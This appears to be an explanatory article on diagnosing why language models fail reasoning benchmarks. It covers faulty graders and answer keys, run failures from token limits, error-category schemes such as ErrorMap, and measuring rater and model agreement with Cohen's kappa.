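# Diagnosing AI reasoning benchmarks with error categories and agreement between models

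## What a wrong answer on a benchmark can mean

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions, mostly in mathematics, science or logic, that researchers use to compare language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). The benchmark's makers supply an answer key, the list of answers they treat as correct. A grader, which may be a short program, another language model or a person, compares each answer with the key, and the model's score is the share marked right. The score shows how often a model fails but not why. Researchers try to find out why by sorting failed answers by the kind of mistake in them and by comparing the failures of different models to see which ones coincide.

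PHYBench, a set of physics problems, contains this one. Three identical balls sit on a smooth surface, touching, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball goes on top. Each ball weighs $P$; find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The key has $\sqrt{6}P/18$, and the grader gave the model zero. Someone who sees only the zero has at least seven explanations to choose from:

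1. The reasoning was bad. The model used a principle where it does not hold, or drew a conclusion that does not follow.
2. The model lacked a fact or a formula that the problem needs.
3. It knew the method and slipped, by dropping a sign, say.
4. The output stopped before the final answer, usually because it ran into a length limit.
5. The answer was right and the grader failed to recognise it.
6. The question is ambiguous, or leaves out something a solver needs.
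7. The answer key is wrong.

The grader was at fault on the rope problem. $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ equals $\sqrt{6}P/18$, as multiplying the top and bottom by $\sqrt{6}$ shows. But PHYBench's grader scores an answer by the number of edits needed to turn its formula into the key's, and two equal formulas can be many edits apart. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this case from an audit of 250 questions, drawn from four physics benchmarks, on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physicists reviewed every question and blamed the question or its key in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 12.

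It is easy to read too much into the figure of 12. Each case got one label, and a defective question or answer key took precedence, so a case where the model reasoned badly about a badly written question was labeled as a question defect. GPT-5.6-Sol is also a very strong model, averaging 79% over four attempts on the 116 questions that survived the audit of HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions). The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, without the tools GPT-5.6-Sol had, averaged 39% on the same questions. Most of its failures there were presumably its own mistakes rather than the result of defective questions or keys.

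The audit includes clear examples of several other causes. The answer key for one HLE-Physics question gave $-\sqrt{2}$ for $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where the angles lie between pairs of stars. That key must be wrong, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative; the model's answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, was correct. A problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, required an energy to three decimal places but didn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. On a problem about an exploding projectile, the model's reasoning was at fault. In all four attempts, it applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land, although the fragments can land at different times.

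It can be hard to tell a slip from a deeper problem. On a question about vacuum diagrams, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of the sum of the factors. It made this error in all four attempts, which makes a slip less likely.

An output may also be marked wrong because it was cut off before the model reached an answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), 49 of 450 outputs from Qwen models on the mathematics benchmark MATH ended without a final answer under a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Plain accuracy scoring counts these outputs as zero, the same as a false proof.

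### The response matrix

Whether a failure belongs to one model, to many, or to the benchmark itself is the question that matters most for diagnosis, and a list of scores cannot settle it. The basic record for the job is the response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question. Each cell holds the model's answer and its mark. Here is a small invented one for six multiple-choice questions, with a cross beside each wrong answer:

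| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | B | D | A | C | A | B | |
| Model X | B | D | C ✗ | C | D ✗ | B | 4/6 |
| Model Y | A ✗ | D | A | C | A | C ✗ | 4/6 |
| Model Z | B | D | C ✗ | C | B ✗ | B | 4/6 |

All three models score 4 out of 6. X and Y miss no question in common, so between them they answer all six correctly. X and Z both miss Q3 and Q5. They chose the same distractor (a wrong option in a multiple-choice question) on Q3 but different ones on Q5. Y's failure on Q1 is idiosyncratic, meaning peculiar to one model, and the failure of X and Z on Q3 is shared, though three models are too few for either label to mean much yet.

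Real models differ in this way too. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of models that score above 60%. The two models in a pair gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, and on 17% to 32% of the 448 expert-level science questions in GPQA. Some of this disagreement comes from unequal accuracy, since a model at 85% and a model at 65% must differ on at least a fifth of the questions. But even the models with the closest scores disagreed substantially.

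The matrix in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) covers 1,348 models and 5,761 questions. It has close to 7.8 million cells, each holding 1 for right or 0 for wrong. This is enough to find out which models get the same questions wrong, but finding out whether they gave the same wrong answer requires keeping the answers themselves. Some cells also need a third value. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), 8.2% of the responses contained no readable answer, mostly because the output was empty or the run had failed, and the analysis at first entered these as missing.

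### Inside one failure, and across many

An error category is a named kind of mistake, and a rater assigns each failed answer to one. The rater may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades answers or labels their mistakes. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) give a judge model the question, the failed answer, the answer key if there is one, and correct answers from other models. The judge model lists the steps that a correct solution needs, checks the failed answer against them, and names the first major error. The method stops there because later errors tend to follow from the first. For example, an answer that uses the right formula but converts kilometres to metres wrongly, and then reaches an absurd conclusion, would count as a unit conversion error. Failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories, including logical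 reasoning error, computation error, factual error and output formatting error.

Sorting errors into categories is the only one of the two tools that uses what the model wrote. Its weakness is that it treats every answer marked wrong as the model's failure. None of the 17 categories covers a wrong answer key or a faulty question, so a correct answer that the grader rejected would presumably be put in one of them anyway, unless someone had removed it first. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports a similar case. One of its word problems was about spotted puppies but never mentioned spots for one group of 702. A model counted those puppies in the total and treated none of them as spotted, which is a fair reading of a defective question. The study's automated inspector classified the answer as a reasoning failure called Collapse. Across 32 Bengali and Chinese versions of this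 problem and one other, the inspector recorded Collapse 27 times, while human reviewers recorded it 4 times in one round and 8 in another.

Model agreement measures how often models succeed together, fail together or give the same answer on the same questions, and it can be measured without reading their reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, used a very simple version. Before any other analysis, the researchers took each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it by hand against the original exam. They found wrong answer keys for two questions in a high-school statistics exam. A single model's failure would not have revealed these errors as easily, because an answer marked wrong can mean that either the model or the key is wrong.

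The rest of the questions they pulled out were correctly keyed. Some were hard, some depended on an image, and some referred to other questions that the models had not seen. So the pattern helped identify questions to check, but a person had to find the reason for it. This also applies to the study of Humanity's Last Exam, where 85 of the 513 questions were missed by all 29 models in the final analysis. The study takes this as a sign of extreme difficulty. That may be right for many of the 85, but a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

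A shared failure does not prove that two systems use the same method, although systems that do should make similar errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort differently but always return the same list.

### Rater agreement and model agreement

Both tools involve agreement, and researchers often measure it with the same statistic, so it is easy to confuse two different kinds of agreement.

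Rater agreement is how often two people, or two judge models, give the same label to the same failed answer. In the physics audit, 196 of the 250 cases had two reviewers, and their labels matched on 140 of those. When agreement is low, the labels are unreliable, because some raters are making mistakes or the categories do not fit the material.

Model agreement is measured between the models under test. A low value is a finding about the models, not a defect in the data, and it is good news for anyone who hopes one model will catch another's mistakes. Language models can also be used to label answers, which makes it easier to confuse the two kinds of agreement. The distinction depends on whether the model is answering the benchmark or labelling answers given by others.

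*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of Cohen's kappa by their inputs. Kappa is normally computed from the labels themselves, but error consistency, a measure of model agreement, computes it from right-or-wrong marks. *HumanVQA* (2026) mixes the two uses. It computes kappa between the marks of models and the consensus marks of human participants on questions about images, then interprets the values with verbal bands that statisticians devised for observers classifying cases. The best models reached about 0.4. A better comparison for that value is the agreement between an individual participant and the other participants in the same study, which was as high as 0.63.

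### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who label at random agree on half the cases if there are two equally likely categories, and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two raters who each put 95% of items in the same category. They would agree by chance on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below the level expected by chance.

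Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

The numerator is how much the raters agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 failed answers as "logic" or "calculation":

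| | Rater 2: logic | Rater 2: calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: logic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: calculation | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.70. Expected agreement is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding the results. By chance, both would say "logic" on 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the answers and "calculation" on 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

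In the physics audit, the two physicists agreed in 140 of 196 cases (0.71). If both used the three labels in the proportions of the final tally, the agreement expected by chance would be about 0.47 and kappa roughly 0.46. In 53 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader or the model, so they mostly disagreed about whether the question or its key was sound.

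Cohen's formula takes two raters. For more than two, many papers report Fleiss's kappa. Artstein and Poesio explain that, despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, a slightly different statistic that pools the raters' labels before calculating chance agreement (it gives 0.39 on the example above). Davies and Fleiss later extended Cohen's kappa itself. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, works with missing labels, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

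No single value of kappa is high enough for every purpose. Many papers borrow the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, which calls agreement "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis by two neurologists. In the table above, if the raters agreed on one more "logic" answer, kappa would rise to about 0.42 and the agreement would count as "moderate" instead of "fair". *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, bases the standard on how the ratings will be used, which seems right. Labels good enough to show that most failures involve calculation may be far too noisy to decide whether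 one question should stay in the benchmark. Even when kappa is high, the labels can be wrong, because two raters can share a misconception.

### The order of work

The steps of a diagnosis have to follow a certain order. Cleaning the runs comes first, because a judge model may well label an argument that stops halfway as a reasoning error. Raters can then sort the remaining failures into categories, but no one should count the labels before testing whether the raters agree. Measuring agreement between models also requires cleaned results, because two models that run out of space on the same long questions would otherwise appear to share a weakness. This comparison produces flags, which are statistical signs that a question deserves review. People who know the subject then check the flagged questions and correct or remove the faulty ones. It is worth asking why several models fail in the same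 way only after this review.

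## Separating failed runs from wrong reasoning

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.08% on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school word problems, when it could write at most eight tokens per answer. With room for 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the prompts and the scoring rule the same in both runs, so the whole difference came from the output limit. Nobody would take the lower score for a measure of arithmetic. At more plausible limits the mistake is easier to make:

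| Output limit (tokens) | Outputs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, the model got 639 problems wrong and looked mediocre. With 1,024 tokens it got only 90 wrong, so most of the 639 were run failures, meaning answers marked wrong because the output was cut off, missing or unreadable. A judge model sorting the 639 into error categories would mostly be reading unfinished solutions. Checks for run failures range from effortless to laborious, and it makes sense to do the easiest first.

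### Did the output finish?

Software that runs language models normally records a finish reason with every output: "length" if the output hit the limit, "stop" or "eos" (end of sequence) if the model ended it. This field is easy to check, but it can flag runs that didn't fail and miss runs that did. In Verma's 256-token run, about 780 outputs hit the limit but 639 answers were wrong, so at least about 140 of the cut-off outputs had already reached the right answer.

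An output can also stop in the middle of an argument with a normal finish reason. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three models 30 times on each of 500 MATH problems. One was NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It hit the output limit in 16 of its 15,000 outputs, and in another 13 it stopped without closing the working section. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) counts working as truncated if it begins but never properly ends, whatever the finish reason.

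If many outputs hit the token limit, the remedy is to raise it and run the test again. Verma recommends doing this on a sample of questions until hardly any output hits the limit and the score stops rising. Qwen3-8B reached that point on GSM8K at about 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed 7 of the 1,319 final answers, none of them from wrong to right. Researchers have to find this point again for each model and task. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model used every token on its working and never started an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program picked up numbers from the working.

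A high token limit usually adds little computation, since most outputs end long before they reach it. Verma's average output grew only from 290 to 293 tokens when the limit quadrupled. But a few long outputs can add a lot of time. Chen allowed 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 outputs used them all, but the last 11 outputs from Llama-3.3-70B took 40 minutes of a 74-minute run. Of the 31 outputs that reached the limit, 25 ended in an exact repeating loop. A higher limit is unlikely to fix a loop, so this is a failure of the model, but it doesn't fit any category of reasoning error.

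Some recent models still run into token limits. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, Qwen3.8-27B gained 3.2 points when the limit rose from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra never hit the lower limit in 500 single-call runs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don’t* (2025) recounts a 2025 dispute over the same issue. Shojaee and colleagues had tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing complexity. Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles take exponentially many steps, so the models may have failed for lack of tokens.

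### Could the grader read the answer?

A finished output may still lack a final answer. A program can easily search for the marker that the prompt asked for, such as a boxed expression. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that on MATH, a missing box was a more common problem than a formula the program could not parse. Someone has to read the output to find out why the answer is missing. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark that includes images, reports a manual check of 25 questions that the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly and the reasoning version missed. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had started a plausible solution but stopped before resolving it. Classifying those 18 as bad reasoning would lead to the conclusion that the reasoning version reasons worse, which its working does not support.

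If the output contains an answer, a program has to extract it. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K outputs. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often extracted a number from the middle of the calculation.

Extraction failures lower some models' scores far more than others', which distorts a comparison more than a uniform loss would. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-matching with a judge model's verdicts for 36 models on 15 tasks. On open-ended mathematics, pattern-matching lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program could not find an answer, and the model dropped about 13 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 27B lost 10.8 points on the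 same tasks, nearly all of them when the program compared the extracted answer with the key. The study limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, so some of its extraction failures may really be cut-off outputs.

Some answer-extraction programs guess when they find no answer. *ABCD* (2026), for example, substitutes a random option if a model gives none. This may do little harm to an average score, but it adds distractors that no model chose to the response matrix, so two models can appear to agree on one by chance. Recording an explicit "no answer" value avoids this. A language model extracts answers better than a list of patterns does, but it requires one more call per output. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a check of 100 such extractions found one clear error, in which the model under test revised its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change.

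The last check is whether the grader recognises equivalent formats. It should accept "x=5" for "5" when the question asks for x, and 0.5 for 1/2 unless the question demands a fraction. Missing units need more care. *AutoVerifier* (2026) has a rule that accepts a bare 6.79 against an answer key of 6.79 Nm, but only because the question asked for newton metres. French and German use a decimal comma, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extraction function that assumes a decimal point.

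Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four common checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Difficult mathematics seldom caused the failures. Spacing and punctuation accounted for 93% of the false rejections by the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but judged the rest correctly. If a log recorded crashes as rejections, readers could not tell these missing verdicts from real rejections. The same checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the number. These rates are for artificial rewrites, and real outputs contain such variations less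 often or in different proportions.

Using a language model to compare answers brings a different risk, which is that it may accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A sensible compromise is to keep every answer the rule-based checker accepts, send only its rejections to a language model, and have a person read a sample of the answers that model accepts. This procedure doesn't catch a faulty answer key or grading rule that makes every model look wrong. Finding those errors requires comparing results across models.

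### Equal limits, unequal effects

*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, from July 2026, applied several of these checks to models under matched output limits. Before any grading, the researchers recorded whether each output had hit the limit and whether a program could find a final answer in it. An output could hit the limit with or without an answer, end normally without a readable answer, or end normally with an answer, right or wrong. These outcomes do not depend on the grader, so a later dispute over correctness cannot change them.

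The study used 150 MATH problems and 150 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. It tested three Qwen models (3.6-Flash, 3.6-Plus and 3.7-Plus) and two DeepSeek models (V4-Flash and V4-Pro), all with reasoning mode off. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs on MATH reached the limit without giving an answer, split evenly across the three models (16, 16 and 17). This happened in 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs on MATH, and in none of either family's outputs on ARC.

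When the limit rose to 8,192 tokens, all five DeepSeek outputs reached an answer. Three were right and two were wrong, so a run failure can conceal a real mistake. On ARC, the higher limit did not change the number of missing answers for either family. The researchers did not run Qwen on MATH at 8,192 tokens, so it is unknown how many of the 49 would have been correct.

Chen's results show the same unevenness between equally accurate models. Nemotron Super and the smaller Nemotron Nano both scored 96.1% on MATH-500. Chen calculated that with a limit of 8,192 tokens, Nano would have lost 4.6% of its correct answers and Super 7.3%, leaving their scores more than two and a half points apart. Llama-3.3-70B, which writes much shorter solutions, would have lost almost nothing.

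### How a shared limit imitates a shared weakness

Suppose two models, given enough tokens, each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other. If the token limit is too low for 20 of 100 questions, both models fail those 20, and each fails 8 of the other 80. On average, they are both right or both wrong on 85.6% of the questions, compared with the 59.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is then (0.856 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.64, whereas it would be 0 if the models had enough tokens for every question.

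In an extreme case, models' errors overlap completely. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only 10% of the token budget that gave their best results. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored 0%, so they missed exactly the same problems, while Grok still scored 83%.

A small study from a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, shows how hard the two kinds of agreement are to separate afterwards. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, gave 15 competition problems to QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B, with 4,096 tokens per attempt. Rathva sorts the failures into three tiers:

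- **Capacity failure:** sound reasoning runs out of tokens.
- **Correlated deductive failure:** several models reach the same wrong answer through the same invalid step.
- **Meta-cognitive override:** a model refutes its own answer and submits it anyway.

In the abstract, Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to capacity (95% interval 48% to 91%) and 2 of 11 to correlated deduction (2% to 52%). The intervals are wide enough to overlap. The override category is based on one run, in which QwQ had 8,192 tokens, showed that 34 could not be the answer, and then submitted 34.

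The 11 errors cannot be individual runs, because the three models solved 4, 3 and 4 problems, so 34 of the 45 runs failed. The 11 are probably problems, since the slides' overlap figures imply that exactly 11 of the 15 problems were missed by at least two of the three models. Truncation accounts for a far larger share of failures when counted by runs. According to the slides, 12 runs ended naturally and 11 of those were correct. Those were the only correct answers, so the other 33 runs all hit the limit and were wrong.

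According to the slides, all three models ended naturally with the same wrong answer on one problem, 196 instead of 756, but these totals allow only one wrong run that ended naturally. If the totals are right, at least two of those answers came from cut-off outputs. On another problem, two models ran out of tokens one step from the end, and the program recorded an intermediate number as the answer with a confidence of 1.0.

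The token limit also affects how to interpret the study's figures for agreement. Of the problems that at least one model in a pair missed, both missed 77% to 92%, depending on the pair. Majority voting among the three models corrected no errors, and Rathva is right that it could not have helped much with these runs. But because 33 of the 34 wrong runs hit the limit, the overlap mostly reflects which problems take these models more than 4,096 tokens. Finding out whether the models share weaknesses in reasoning would require rerunning all 15 problems with a higher limit.

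### Exclude run failures or report them separately

Researchers have to decide what to do with the run failures that remain after the reruns. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable responses, about 1.3% of the total, out of its accuracy figures on the grounds that they reflect "genuine model issues", such as contradictory answers or endless repetition, and not limits of the parser. That seems a better reason to include them than to leave them out, because a model that gives two contradictory answers has failed to answer the question.

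Excluding failed runs also changes the mix of questions. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave no extractable answer on 3.3% to 8.1% of MATH problems at the four easier levels and on 18.1% at the hardest. Leaving those problems out makes the test easier for that model, and two models with different failed runs are scored on different questions.

*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* shows how much a comparison between models can depend on how failed runs are counted. Under rule-based grading at 2,048 tokens, the Qwen models were right in 373 of 450 MATH outputs (82.9%) and the DeepSeek models in 225 of 300 (75.0%). Dropping the outputs that hit the limit without an answer raises these figures to 93.0% and 76.3%, so Qwen's lead grows from 8 points to 17. But many of DeepSeek's failures were apparently correct answers in a format the grading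 rules rejected. When the researchers had three judge models review rejected answers and counted those that all three accepted, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points. This reversal is also hard to interpret, because the judges reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected outputs but only 24 of Qwen's 77, as most of the rest had no answer to review.

Reporting failed runs separately removes the need to choose a single accuracy figure. Twist and colleagues report the share of outputs with complete working, the accuracy over all outputs, and the accuracy over complete outputs. They omit the last figure when ten or fewer outputs are complete. In several of their fine-tuned models, accuracy on complete outputs stayed high while the share of complete outputs fell sharply, which neither accuracy figure would have shown alone.

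When raters sort the remaining failures into categories, the results should include the number of run failures. For model agreement, kappa is worth calculating twice, once on the questions that both models finished and once on all questions, with run failures counted as wrong. If the second value is much higher, run failures are producing much of the apparent agreement. The first value is also biased, because it leaves out questions that tend to be long and hard, and a shared weakness may be most likely to appear on those.

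## Building a set of error categories

Once the run failures are out of the way, researchers have to decide what kinds of mistake to look for in the remaining wrong answers. The makers of MMLU-Pro did this by hand. They had experts read 120 randomly chosen wrong answers by GPT-4o, then the best model on their benchmark, and *MMLU-Pro* (2024) gives the result:

| Category | Share of the 120 errors |
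|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39% |
| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% |
| Calculation | 12% |
| No option selected | 5% |
| Misunderstood question | 4% |
| Generation problem | 2% |
| Faulty annotation | 2% |
| Answer extraction | 1% |

GPT-4o is long out of date, and with a sample of 120, each of the two largest shares has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so we can't conclude from the table that reasoning errors outnumbered gaps in knowledge. The table is more useful for showing how much judgement goes into a set of categories, since other decisions about the same 120 answers would have produced different percentages. The experts separated calculation from reasoning because a developer can give a model a calculator. They counted some incorrect financial calculations as a lack of knowledge, presumably because the model didn't know the right method. They also had categories for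 run failures and faulty annotations, so they didn't have to attribute every error to the model.

### Decisions that shape the counts

Researchers can write their categories before reading any failures. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) did so for GPT-4's solutions to 100 problems. Following the order in which a solver works, it asked whether the model recalled the concepts it needed, turned them into the right equations, and got the algebra and arithmetic right. The paper reports that 80 of the solutions contained an error. GPT-4 failed at the concepts in 34 of them, at the equations in 15 and at the computation in 30, and it misread one problem.

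Fixed categories let researchers compare models tested years apart, but they cover only mistakes that someone expected. An "other" option should reveal the gaps. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the judge model used that option in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified. The list may have been nearly complete, but the judge was also told to include any category that even partly matched, so it would seldom need "other".

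Drawing the categories from the failures can reveal mistakes nobody expected, but the categories then depend on which failures the researchers sampled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a mixed approach to failed database and file-system tasks. An AI agent grouped the failures, starting from the three phases of an earlier scheme for software repair. The researchers then edited the groups to remove overlaps and fixed seven categories per dataset before running their main experiment. Fixing the categories beforehand is sensible because it prevents anyone from adjusting a definition to suit the results.

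Many failures fit more than one category. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, half of them did, so their single labels depended on the order in which the program tested the categories. Single labels give shares that add up to 100%. Allowing several labels per answer preserves more information but makes the shares harder to compare, since one answer can count three times. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025), a study of 36 wrong answers in earth science, attributes 5.5 perception errors to GPT-4o, which suggests that it counted an answer with two causes as half a case under each.

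Allowing several labels doesn't help if their definitions overlap. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) used 11 categories, including both "methodological errors" and "approach errors", and both "incomplete reasoning" and "rushed conclusions". A rater could reasonably give two of these labels to a single mistake.

Raters also need to know whether to label every error or only the first decisive one. Labelling only the first works well for a proof where each line depends on the one before. It works less well for a solution with independent parts, because a later mistake may be unrelated to the first, and a developer would want to know about both.

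The hardest decision is whether a category should describe what went wrong or why. *MMMU* (2023) sorted 150 errors that GPT-4V made on questions with images, aiming to identify the root cause of each. It counted a misread picture as a perceptual error if the model got the left-to-right order wrong, but as a lack of knowledge if the model misread the picture because it lacked specialist knowledge.

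Categories for causes are more useful for deciding what to fix, but the rater has to infer a cause that the answer may not show. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, when in fact transfer RNA does. The model may have learned a false fact or confused the two molecules' roles, and the sentence is the same either way. Visible mistakes are probably safer to label. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two judge models agreed far more often on categories with an obvious sign than on subtle ones.

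### ErrorMap, followed through one answer

ErrorMap, a method by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, uses a judge model to name the first major error in each failed answer, then derives its categories from those names. The judge in all the experiments was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

One of the failed answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The question, from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, was to solve $a^3+b^3+c^3=2001$ in positive integers. The answer key has three solutions, the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1.

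1. The judge receives its material, including up to three correct answers from other models. These are most useful for a question like this one, where the key gives the solutions but no argument.
2. The judge lists what a correct solution needs, in this case six things: set an upper limit for the numbers, assume an order to avoid duplicate work, check every possible value of the largest number, find the solution, give all its orderings, and state that there are no others.
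3. The judge looks for each item in the failed answer, rates it and quotes the relevant passage. Gemini correctly showed that no number could exceed 12, assumed an order, and found 10, 10 and 1. The judge rated the search only partly correct, because Gemini tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number and then stopped. It also rated the orderings partly correct. Gemini listed all three in its working but put only (1, 10, 10) in the final box. It never stated that there were no other solutions.
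4. The judge summarises the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words, here "Incomplete solution set".
5. A model groups the labels from all the failed answers. It proposes categories from a first batch of up to 500 labels, revises them as it reads further batches, and reviews the final list. The instructions allow at most 25 categories, with names of up to five words, and forbid overlaps and vague names such as "Miscellaneous".
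6. The model assigns each label to the one category that fits best. It can then repeat the grouping inside a category to produce subcategories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present the Gemini answer as an example of "missing required element".

The label is defensible, but a different one would have been too, because the gap in the search comes earlier in the working than the incomplete final answer. Gemini skipped three cases, in which the two largest numbers are 10 and 9, 10 and 8, or 9 and 9. The third number's cube would have to be 272, 489 or 543, and none of these is a perfect cube. The gap therefore made the proof incomplete without making the answer wrong, and the judge was instructed to identify the error that made the answer wrong.

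If the judge had named the gap instead, the answer would probably have been grouped under "counting/enumeration error", which covers omitted cases, or "incomplete reasoning". The grouping stage receives only the short label, so the six ratings and their quotations don't affect the category. They remain available to anyone who wants to understand this failure.

The judge is also instructed to leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error. This should remove some correct answers that a grader rejected, although the judge is first told that the answer was marked incorrect.

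### What ErrorAtlas contains

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call their 17 error categories ErrorAtlas. They drew the categories from models' failures on datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, about 7,000 in total, so weak models and hard datasets are overrepresented. The models named in the results, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error frequencies may not hold for current models. Other researchers can reuse the categories without repeating the grouping, but they would then be sorting failures into categories fixed in advance.

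These were the six most frequent categories in the published statistics:

| Category | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |

Missing elements turned up in 82 of 83 models and 31 of 35 datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of failure. They may be right, but some of these omissions depend on how much detail the reference answer includes. When asked what Tasmar contains, GPT-4o said it was a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and explained how it works. The reference also lists 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides, and the judge labelled the answer an omission. Many people asking that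 question would have been satisfied with the reply.

The table's ranking is also uncertain, because another list of the same 17 categories, described as running from most to least prevalent, starts with logical reasoning error. The raw counts may explain the difference. Three benchmarks alone contributed 947 logical reasoning errors, which is over 13% of the 7,049 failures analysed. If those 947 belong to the same sample, 9.1% cannot be a simple share of all failures and is presumably an average over datasets or models. Logical reasoning errors could then be the most common overall, while missing elements are the most common on a typical dataset.

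### Where reasoning ends

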